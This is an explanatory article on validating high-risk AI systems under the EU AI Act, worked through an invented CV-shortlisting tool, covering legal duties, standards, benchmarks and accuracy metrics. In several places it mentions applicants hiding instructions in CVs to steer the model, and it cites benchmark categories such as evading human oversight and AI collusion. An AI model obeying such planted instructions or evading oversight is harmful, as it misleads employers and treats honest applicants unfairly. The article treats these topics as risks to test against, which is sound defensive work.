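# Validating AI systems beyond accuracy: reliability, security, human oversight and whole-process testing

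## What validation means and what risk-based law asks for

Validation means showing, with evidence, that an AI system is fit for its intended purpose in the setting where people will use it. The intended purpose is the use, users and conditions that the developer specifies. Evidence can come from tests on stored data, trials with real users, deliberate attacks, or records from a running system. The most familiar evidence is a figure for accuracy, which is how well a system performs its task. It is most commonly measured by statistical accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets several requirements besides accuracy for systems that could seriously harm people, and a good accuracy score doesn't show that a system meets them.

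The following example and its figures are invented. A software company sells a tool in which a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reads job applications and recommends which ones to shortlist. An employer uses it on 10,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 come from qualified applicants, and a recruiter makes the decision on each application. Even if the seller reports high accuracy on its own test data, the employer doesn't know whether the tool would give the same application the same recommendation twice, whether an applicant could steer it with a hidden sentence in a CV, or whether the recruiter would notice a bad recommendation.

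### Verification, benchmarking and validation

Verification is narrower than validation. It checks whether a system meets its written specification. A specification for the shortlisting tool might require a recommendation for every application, a short reason with each, and no use of the applicant's date of birth. The tool can pass all of those checks and still recommend the wrong people, because the specification doesn't define "qualified" in a way an engineer can check. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) make the same distinction in a final draft on verifying and validating AI systems, which went back to its committee in October 2025. They tie verification to specifications and validation to what users and organisations need, including unstated needs. They claim only that this distinction works for some AI systems.

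Benchmarking means running a system on a fixed set of tasks and comparing its score with the scores of other systems. ISO/IEC treat it as one of several evaluation methods, along with statistical analysis and measures of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Benchmarks are good for ranking models on the same tasks, but they help with validation only to the extent that those tasks resemble the real use. For example, a top score on English-language office CVs is weak evidence of how well a system will handle Dutch applications for nursing posts.

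### Why a specification check falls short for a learned system

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so a tester can read a rule, work out the right output and compare it with what the program produces. The developer of a learned system instead supplies examples and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If past recruiters favoured graduates of certain universities, a model trained on their decisions can pick up that preference even though nobody wrote it down. A tester who reads only the specification and the code will not find it, so testers also need to examine the training data.

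Outputs can also vary, so a single successful run proves rather little. Many language models choose their words partly by chance, and the same application can get different recommendations on different runs. Small changes to the input can change the output too. ISO/IEC list both problems among the reasons AI systems are hard to verify and validate.

The setting in which a system is used can change after testing. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers tested on roads full of human drivers. As more cars drive themselves, the roads stop resembling the test conditions, and testers may no longer know in advance what the right result of a test would be. For the shortlisting tool, the change might be an employer hiring for a new kind of job or applicants using AI to write their applications. Software updates can have a similar effect because the version in use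 is no longer the one that passed.

Formal methods, which ISO/IEC recommend as a complement to testing, can close part of the gap by proving mathematically that a stated property always holds, for instance that small changes to an input never flip an output. But someone must first state the property precisely, which is hard for a requirement like "recommends the people a competent recruiter would want to interview".

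### Model, system and process

Much confusion about test results comes from treating the model, the system and the process as one thing, when each can fail separately. The model is the trained component that turns an application's text into a recommendation. The system is the model plus everything built around it, including the software that extracts text from uploaded files, the instructions given to the model, and the screen that shows the recommendation. The process is what happens when people use the system, from an applicant submitting an application to the employer sending a letter.

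If the extraction software drops the second page of a CV, the model may judge the first page well, but the system still fails the applicant. Even when the whole system works as designed, a recruiter with forty applications left at the end of the day may accept every recommendation unread. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is a failure of the process, and no test of the model could reveal it. Accuracy figures usually describe only the model, although the outcome for the applicant depends on the whole process.

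### How a system becomes high-risk

Risk-based regulation imposes stricter legal duties on uses that could cause more harm. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly carry transparency duties. The fourth level covers everything else.

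The classification rules in the European Commission's *Article 6* page provide two routes into the high-risk class:

- A system enters by the product route if it is a safety component of a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A medical device can qualify this way.
- A system enters by the Annex III route if its use appears on a list that includes education, employment and access to essential services.

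Annex III has exceptions, for instance for a narrow procedural task or for work that only prepares a human assessment. The seller of the shortlisting tool almost certainly couldn't rely on the second exception, even though a recruiter decides every case. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and evaluating someone's suitability for a job from their personal data is a clear case of profiling.

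The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts from the intended purpose specified by the provider. The same language model can therefore be used in a high-risk hiring tool and in a newsletter-editing tool that carries almost no duties.

Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer; an employer that built its own tool would be both. Most of the duties that matter for validation fall on the provider, who controls the model and the system, but the deployer controls staffing, workload and the working day. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that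 the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This is a reasonable concern for the shortlisting tool, because its seller can put a warning on the screen but cannot give the recruiter more time.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The requirements sit in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Six articles bear most directly on validation, and the European Commission publishes them with the amendments of 2026 worked in:

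- Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through the system's whole life, with tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has fixed beforehand.
- Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data that suit the intended purpose and represent the people concerned well enough, and it obliges the provider to look for harmful biases and deal with them.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically in logs.
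- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, together with instructions for use that give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they can expect.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it.
- Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

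In Article 10, "validation data" has its machine-learning meaning: data that developers use to evaluate and tune a model during development. Having such data does not mean that anyone has validated the system. The Act comes closest to validation in the wider sense in Article 9(6), which requires testing to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the legal requirements.

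Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Robustness concerns unintended errors, faults and changed conditions, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attempts to change how the system behaves or to extract its data. The same standard applies to all three, and nothing in the paragraph lets a provider make up for missing security with extra accuracy. Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance in how the provider implements the measures, but the provider must still meet each requirement.

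Article 15 requires steady levels of performance. This is compatible with the ISO/IEC draft's remark that consistent behaviour is not always desirable when the environment changes, because a system may have to change its outputs to keep its performance steady.

It is less clear how much the article demands in practice. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate".

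### The new dates and the amended text

As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I. Legislators postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were both late.

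Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The 2026 regulation postponed the requirements without weakening their wording. It leaves Articles 9, 12, 13, 14 and 15 unchanged and amends Article 10 mostly by moving a paragraph. The old Article 10(5) exceptionally allowed providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. That permission and its safeguards are now in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers. An employer could therefore use it to check the shortlisting tool for bias, if the check is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

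Two additions elsewhere affect how the unchanged articles work:

- New Article 42(3) treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies the conditions in the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act. That law already contained the rule.
- New Article 2(13) provides for the Commission to limit specific duties for product-route systems where the product law protects people at least as well. Hiring tools cannot benefit from this.

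Recital 37 of the same regulation lists the problems that the high-risk requirements are meant to address. Poor accuracy shares one item with poor robustness, and the other items are bias, unpredictable model behaviour, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

### Harmonised standards and conformity assessment

A duty such as "appropriate" robustness is too general to test against directly. The standard approach in EU product law, which the European Ombudsman traces to 1985, is for legislation to set the essential requirements and European standards to supply the technical detail. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* describes how the European standardisation organisations, led by CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request.

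A standard published by those bodies gains legal effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the finished text accurately reflects the Act, then submits it for citation. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system conforming to a cited standard meets the law, which is called a presumption of conformity. This presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard doesn't create a presumption of conformity on human oversight. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use them has to make its own case for compliance.

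Conformity assessment establishes whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. For products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, the AI requirements become part of the product's existing assessment, which may involve a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. For most systems in Annex III, including those used in employment, Article 43 requires internal control, without a notified body. Under the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation.

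So the seller of the shortlisting tool will in effect assess its own tool. If its file contains an excellent accuracy study but nothing on attacks or oversight, the procedure provides no outside examiner who could object before the tool goes on sale. An authority may ask for the file later, possibly after something has gone wrong.

### Banks and medical devices

Other regulated fields had reached similar conclusions about accuracy. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators to replace 2011 guidance, warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Validation under this guidance covers a model's reliability and limitations, the soundness of its design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring in use. The guidance is not binding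 and excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank's own language-model hiring tool would fall outside it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announces only a request for information on banks' use of such systems. In Europe, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the binding law on medical devices, requires device software to be repeatable, reliable and able to perform in line with its intended use, and requires developers to take account of risk management and information security. Because medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I after the 2026 amendments, the assessment of a high-risk AI device will also have to cover that Act's requirements from August 2028, subject to any limits the Commission sets under Article 2(13).

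## Planning the validation: what evidence each legal duty needs

Before testing begins, a validation plan sets out what evidence a provider will collect and what result will count as a pass. Teams without a plan tend to measure what is easy to measure, which for a learned system is usually accuracy, because the developers already have examples with known answers and a script that computes the score. These teams can end up with many accuracy figures and several compliance gaps, meaning legal duties for which they have no adequate evidence.

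### From intended purpose to testable claims

The plan starts from the intended purpose, because that determines what evidence is adequate. For the invented shortlisting tool, the seller might write that it reads English-language applications for office jobs and recommends whether to shortlist each one. The statement might add that a trained recruiter sees the recommendation with a short reason and decides every case. The plan should also record the scale of use. The employer receives 10,000 applications a year, or about 40 per working day, so it would learn little from a trial in which recruiters study five applications at leisure.

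A narrow purpose is easier to validate, but it restricts what the seller can offer. If a hospital bought this tool to hire nurses, nobody would have validated it for that use.

Article 9 also requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that the provider can predict from how people behave. An employer might use the tool to choose staff for redundancy. More likely, a recruiter will sort the list to put recommended applications first and never open the rest. The tool's output is then the decision, regardless of what the seller wrote about human review.

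The planner then lists the harms, ideally taking the people involved one by one. A qualified applicant may miss the shortlist. An honest applicant may lose a place to someone who hid instructions to the model in a CV. The employer may waste interviews on the wrong people. Recruiters should help write this list because they know things the seller doesn't, such as how many applicants send a photograph of a printed CV.

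A harm becomes testable once the planner restates it as a claim that a result could prove false, such as "The same application gets the same recommendation as a PDF and as a Word file." "The tool is robust" is too vague to test because nobody can say what result would contradict it. The table shows part of a plan for the invented tool. Where it refers to a set limit, a real plan would give a number, which depends on how serious each kind of error is.

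| Harm | Claim | Test | Acceptance criterion | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants miss the shortlist | The tool recommends qualified applicants for every type of job it covers | Run it on applications that experienced recruiters have already judged | Missed applicants stay below the set limit for each job type | Seller's head of data science |
| Applicants from one group lose out | Equally qualified applicants get similar recommendations | Compare error rates between groups | Differences stay below the set limit | Seller's compliance officer |
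| The outcome depends on luck or file type | An application gets the same recommendation every time | Repeat runs and convert files | Changed recommendations stay below the set limit | Seller's quality lead |
| An applicant cheats | Hidden text does not change a recommendation | Plant instructions in unqualified applicants' CVs | Successful attacks stay below the set limit | Security tester from outside the development team |
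| A recruiter passes on the tool's mistake | Recruiters catch wrong recommendations at their normal workload | Mix known errors into a realistic day's work | Recruiters correct at least the set share | Employer's head of recruitment |
| An application disappears | Every application reaches the recruiter, even when the tool fails | Shut the tool down mid-run and send unreadable files | No application goes missing | Employer's IT manager |

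The last two tests need the employer's staff and software, so the seller cannot run them alone. The contract should specify who provides the recruiters.

### Why the criteria come before the results

Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds before testing. Otherwise, a team that has seen its results can always choose a limit that they satisfy. Suppose the tool changes its recommendation for 6% of applications when testers convert the file. If nobody has set a limit, 6% will look tolerable to the people who must ship the product next month.

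Besides the limit, the team has to fix in advance the version under test, the test data, the number of runs and the rule for discarding a faulty run. Otherwise it can try ten versions on the same data and report the best score, which will overstate the tool's performance because some of the winning margin is luck. If the plan has to change, for example because somebody publishes a new kind of attack, the evidence stays usable if the team writes a dated amendment giving the reason before it runs the affected test.

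Naming one person for each claim prevents a common failure, in which everyone assumes that somebody else has tested security. That person should be able to say that the tool has failed without damaging their own project. A small company with nobody in that position can ask the customer or an outside reviewer to read the results.

Many organisations seem to lack this kind of structure. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners, mostly in German. They found that organisations often had no structured way to record their legal duties, pass changes in the law on to projects, or keep evidence over a system's life. The study shows that the problem exists, but it had too few participants to reliably estimate how common it is.

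### What an accuracy report proves

Suppose the seller already has a good accuracy report. To produce it, the seller ran the tool on past applications and recorded how often its recommendations agreed with experienced recruiters' judgements. The next table compares that report with the duties it might have to provide evidence for.

| Duty | What the accuracy report proves | What it leaves unproven | Evidence that would fill the gap |
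|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider measured one risk, wrong recommendations | Whether it looked for other risks and fixed thresholds first | A dated list of harms and misuses, with claims, thresholds and results |
| Data (Article 10) | How the tool performs on one set of applications | Whether those applications resemble the real ones, and whether the training data carry old biases | Records of where the data came from, a comparison with actual applicants, and error rates by group |
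| Logging (Article 12) | Nothing | Whether anyone can reconstruct a past recommendation | An exercise in which a reviewer traces sample cases from the logs alone |
| Transparency (Article 13) | The accuracy figure that the instructions must contain | Whether recruiters understand the output and its limits | Complete instructions, and a check of what recruiters understood from them |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | How often the tool errs when nobody intervenes | Whether recruiters notice errors and can override or stop the tool | Trials with known errors at a realistic workload |
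| Accuracy (Article 15) | Average performance on the test data | Performance on each type of job, and next year | Results by job type, and monitoring in use |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Performance on clean, readable files | Behaviour on repeated runs, damaged files and during faults | Repeated runs, altered inputs and deliberate faults |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance when nobody attacks | Resistance to hidden instructions and attempts to extract data | Attacks by skilled testers on the complete system |

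Some of these gaps are easy to close. The seller can split its existing results by job type in an afternoon. Splitting them by age or ethnic origin takes more care, because the seller needs a lawful way to obtain that information. The gap in human oversight takes the most effort to close, because recruiters have to be pulled away from their work.

A more accurate tool does less harm in ordinary use, but its accuracy is little evidence for the other rows. An attacker writes an application unlike any in the test set, so the accuracy score gives no information about how the tool will handle it. A tool that agrees with expert recruiters on nearly every ordinary application could still follow a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate.

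### The objection that the provider marks its own work

A provider could object that this table lists more evidence than the law requires, since the Act sets no numerical thresholds and lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance.

The law sets no number for robustness, but Article 9 requires the provider to choose the thresholds itself. The provider therefore needs a robustness threshold and a result to compare with it, and an accuracy study on clean files supplies neither. Without a legal number, though, no official can show that the tool falls short of one, and a provider that chooses undemanding limits might go unchallenged for years.

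The evidence must show as much under self-assessment as under external assessment, although a different party examines it first. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, point out that internal control and assessment by a notified body both require verifiable evidence covering design, development, deployment and monitoring after sale.

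The case against accuracy-only evaluation is therefore strongest when the file contains no evidence on a duty, and much weaker when it contains a little evidence. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether fifty attempted attacks are enough for a hiring tool, and the Act gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

### Which European standards are ready

Harmonised standards should eventually narrow that disagreement, but only one of the relevant standards was ready by autumn 2026. In July, CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) the publication of EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it.

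BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. This is the set of procedures a company uses to design, test, document and correct its products. The October 2025 draft, available through iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on responsibilities, verification and validation, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale. The standard is a good framework for a validation plan, but the presumption of conformity it brings covers only the provider's procedures, not the tool's security or human oversight.

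The standards on those subjects were unfinished in July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, recorded their status. It listed these as under development, with "prEN" marking a draft European standard:

- risk management (prEN 18228)
- logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3)
- cybersecurity (prEN 18282)
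- bias (prEN 18283)
- quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284)
- conformity assessment (prEN 18285)

Standards on accuracy, the property that providers are most used to measuring, are further behind. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, shows that work on part 4 of the prEN 18229 series, which covers accuracy, began only on 4 August 2026. ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems, was still in development in July.

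CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A project registered in August is very unlikely to meet that date. The requirements apply to hiring tools only from December 2027, so the standards may still be ready before then, though perhaps too late for a provider that has to design its tests now.

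Providers sometimes turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a published international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. In May 2024, the EU's AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text, according to the newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by adamleonsmith.

### What public benchmarks cover

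While the standards are incomplete, a provider may hope to fill some of the gaps with published benchmark scores for the underlying language model. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how far well-known benchmarks match the Act's concerns. It took its categories from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the Act's duties for makers of such models into more concrete commitments. The code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (ways it tends to behave).

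The researchers chose six benchmarks, five of them from the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and collected all 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the categories each one tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, labelled the full set. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

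The researchers calculated the share of each benchmark's relevant questions that fell into each category, then averaged the shares across benchmarks so that the largest benchmark would not dominate. The tendency to make things up averaged 61.6%, lack of reliable performance 31.2% and discriminatory bias 17.2%. The total exceeds 100% because a question can have several labels. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with other AI systems.

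The large shares overstate how well these topics were tested. Most of the questions about making things up came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where any wrong answer counted, even if the model simply didn't know the right one. One benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96.4% of the bias questions. Reliability seemed well covered, but none of the six systematically tested whether a model gives the same answer on another day or after a small change to the question, both of which a buyer of the shortlisting tool would want to know.

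The study has limits that matter for a hiring tool. The researchers examined only six benchmarks, deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics, and did not count the private evaluations that AI companies commission. More importantly, the categories describe dangers from powerful general-purpose models, whereas Articles 9 to 15 concern high-risk systems. For example, "evading human oversight" means that a model can hide its actions from the people monitoring it. A recruiter who accepts a bad recommendation without reading it is a different problem, and the zero in that category is not evidence about it. *Bench-2-CoP* is good evidence that general benchmark scores cannot replace a validation plan, but it doesn't measure the gaps in any hiring tool's file.

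*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tried to build benchmarks around the Act itself. It translated the Act's ethical principles into technical requirements and tested 12 language models, all now superseded. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on five principles and averaged the results into an overall score. Mistral-7B scored only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety, but near-perfect scores for privacy and for social and environmental effects raised its overall score to 0.72. Every model scored 1 for protection of users' data, which is one part of the privacy score, because the tests could not detect memorised personal data in any of them.

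The researchers did not score the sixth principle, human oversight, because they concluded that it concerns how people deploy and use the whole system and places no technical requirement on the model alone. They also found no adequate way to measure whether a language model's outputs can be explained.

The project continued after 2024. *VERA* (2026), a paper on a dashboard for reading such results, reports that COMPL-AI connects 12 of its 18 technical requirements to public benchmarks and keeps a public leaderboard. eeNews Europe's *LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models* reports that, in a later evaluation, two small DeepSeek models ranked last for cybersecurity on that leaderboard. A seller choosing a model for its tool could use such a result to reject a weak candidate early. The seller would still have to test its own finished system by attacking it. COMPL-AI's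 creators also state that it is not official auditing software.

### Mappings and compliance checkers

Buscemi and colleagues come closest to a ready-made list of evidence. They grouped the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, divided these into 48 smaller ones, and attached 66 activities for checking them. They labelled each activity as a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. They noted whether each one applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

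Counting their labels gives 53 controls and 13 tests, but the balance varies greatly between duties. Five of the seven activities for Article 15 are tests, including deliberate faults and simulated attacks. Only one of the seven, a check on the model's stated confidence, falls under accuracy. All seven activities for Article 14 are controls, and one confirms that a human operator can take over from the system at any time. The shortlisting tool would pass that check with a working override button even if no recruiter ever pressed it, so a planner using this list should add a trial with real recruiters.

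The mapping includes no pass marks for its activities. Its creators applied it to a system for detecting cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks, which was under development with the vehicle maker Scania. This showed that engineers can fill in the mapping for a real product, but did not test whether it would expose a system that breaks the law.

Free online compliance checkers are meant to be a quicker route. With most of them, the user answers questions about an AI system and receives a short report. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and studied 12 closely. They wrote six test scenarios, including one about a provider of CV-screening software, and ran each through eight questionnaire-based tools, producing 48 reports.

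Ten of the 12 checkers covered banned practices and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, and none of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered any of them. A seller of hiring software would probably learn from such a tool that its product is high-risk, but get little help deciding what to test. COMPL-AI is one of the four checkers that covered Article 15.

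The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may", and most sentences with words like "must" or "need" restated a duty without giving a step to take. None of the tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. However, many of the tools offer only to classify a system, and Tao and colleagues measured which articles the tools addressed, not whether every answer was legally correct. They advise using the checkers for first orientation and never as evidence of compliance.

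A planner might instead ask an AI assistant which duties apply. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports a contest in which assistants answered experts' questions about the Act. The best scored around 90%, and the worst scored about 30 percentage points lower. Even the weaker ones generally wrote in a highly professional style, so a planner without legal knowledge could not have told from the writing which answers to trust.

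## Testing accuracy: metrics, test data, thresholds and sample size

Accuracy in the AI Act means more than statistical accuracy. In early 2022 the civil liberties group ICCL objected that the draft Act wrongly relied on accuracy metrics, pointing out that a cancer test can have high "accuracy" and still miss many cancers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), which tells the European standards bodies what to write, defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for. Statistical accuracy is one of several possible ways to measure that.

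The provider therefore has to decide what counts as good performance for its system and justify that decision. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system, report its accuracy for specific groups of people, and include signed and dated test reports.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, break this decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and what score to accept. They argue that each choice involves a value judgement about which errors and risks are tolerable. Their legal and technical analysis uses the detection of melanoma, a skin cancer, as its example. It identifies these judgements but doesn't measure how often providers get them wrong.

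### Which errors a metric counts

In the invented hiring example, 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are qualified. Suppose the shortlisting tool recommends 90% of the qualified applicants and rejects 95% of the others. These rates describe the tool alone, before a recruiter corrects its errors or lets them through.

| | Tool recommends | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
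| Not qualified | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Four common metrics come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of unqualified applicants whom it rejects: 8,550 / 9,000 = 95%.
- Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified: 900 / 1,350 = 66.7%.
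- Statistical accuracy is the share of all recommendations that are correct: (900 + 8,550) / 10,000 = 94.5%.

A program that rejects everyone would have a statistical accuracy of 90%, because 9,000 of the 10,000 applicants are unqualified, but it would never find anyone to interview. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate.

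Statistical accuracy also gives equal weight to rejecting a qualified applicant and interviewing an unqualified one. Consider a second tool that rejects 450 qualified applicants and recommends only 100 unqualified ones. It makes 550 errors, the same number as the first, so its statistical accuracy is also 94.5%, but its sensitivity is only 55%. An employer with few interviewers might prefer the second tool, but the 350 additional qualified applicants it rejects would be worse off. Choosing a metric means deciding how much weight to give their loss. A seller who reports only precision gives it none, because precision is calculated only from the applicants a tool recommends.

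Precision also has the weakness of depending on the share of applicants who are qualified. If only 200 of the 10,000 were qualified, the first tool would recommend 180 of them along with 490 unqualified people. Precision would fall to 27% with no change in sensitivity or specificity. A buyer can't interpret a precision figure without knowing how many of the test applicants were qualified.

Many models produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the system makes a recommendation or raises an alert. A lower cut-off finds more of the positive cases but produces more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing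 models, but it does not show how many errors to expect at the cut-off people actually use.

### Combining metrics into one score

The most common way to combine several metrics into a single number is the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS / (P + S). The first tool scores higher, at 0.77 against 0.67 for the second, but 0.77 alone doesn't show whether the tool's errors fall mainly on applicants or on the employer. A variant lets the team give one component more weight, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the weight acts non-linearly, which makes it hard for an outsider to work out the judgement behind it.

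A more open method weights the errors explicitly. If one rejected qualified applicant counts as much as U wasted interviews, the first tool has a weighted error total of 450 + 100U and the second 100 + 450U. At U = 1 they tie. At U = 5 the first tool is much better, at 950 against 2,350, and at U = 0.5 the second is better, at 325 against 500. U has to come from outside the calculation. The method also assumes that the two harms belong on one scale, which is controversial when one of them is a death from an undetected melanoma. In hiring the stakes are lower, but the two kinds of error still harm different people.

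Reporting each metric separately keeps the judgement visible, but the team still has to set a pass mark for each metric and can be stricter about one than another. Annex IV explicitly calls for separate figures for groups of people, though not for separate metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may apply to metrics too. It surely does for the hiring tool, because the employer needs to know about both the 100 and the 450.

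### Test data that match real use

Test applications should resemble the ones the employer will receive. If the seller added 1,000 hopeless applications to its test set, the tool's statistical accuracy would rise even though the tool had not improved.

The mix of cases in the test data can greatly affect a model's accuracy score. Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, sells a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and very few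 of them had sepsis. Much of the overall score therefore probably comes from telling fairly healthy people from seriously ill ones, which is the easier part of the task.

An average can also hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 qualified applicants trained abroad, and the tool recommends 60 of them and 840 of the other 900. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but its sensitivity is 60% for applicants who trained abroad and 93.3% for the rest.

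Developers commonly draw test data by stratified sampling, which keeps the share of each chosen characteristic the same in the sample as in the full data. Combining several characteristics, such as sex, ethnicity and age, soon produces groups too small to sample this way. Developers then often preserve the shares one characteristic at a time, so the results for a combined group such as Black women may be unreliable. Choosing the characteristics is a value judgement, because developers don't measure accuracy separately for groups they didn't think to list.

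A sample that matches each group's real share can still contain too few people from a small group. A random test set of 1,000 applications would include about 100 qualified applicants, and about ten of those would have trained abroad. If the tool recommended six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 26% to 88%. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples.) That range is too wide to distinguish a serious problem from none. The seller should collect extra applications from small groups, then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall score.

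Dutta and colleagues' subgroup results have the same pattern. The interval ran from 0.88 to 0.89 for White patients, with 4,520 sepsis cases, and from 0.85 to 0.94 for patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, with 36 cases.

### Wrong reference answers

Every metric so far compares the tool's output with a reference answer, which here is an experienced recruiter's judgement. Recruiters make mistakes, and a few wrong judgements can badly distort the result when one class is much larger than the other.

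Suppose the recruiters judge every qualified applicant correctly but wrongly mark 2% of the 9,000 unqualified applicants as qualified. That adds 180 people to the "qualified" group, for a total of 1,180. If the tool treats these 180 like other unqualified applicants, it rejects 171 and recommends nine. Its measured sensitivity is then 909 / 1,180, or 77%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. Recruiters' errors can also make the tool's results look better than they are. A model trained on these recruiters' past decisions may repeat their mistakes, and the test will count each repeated mistake as a success.

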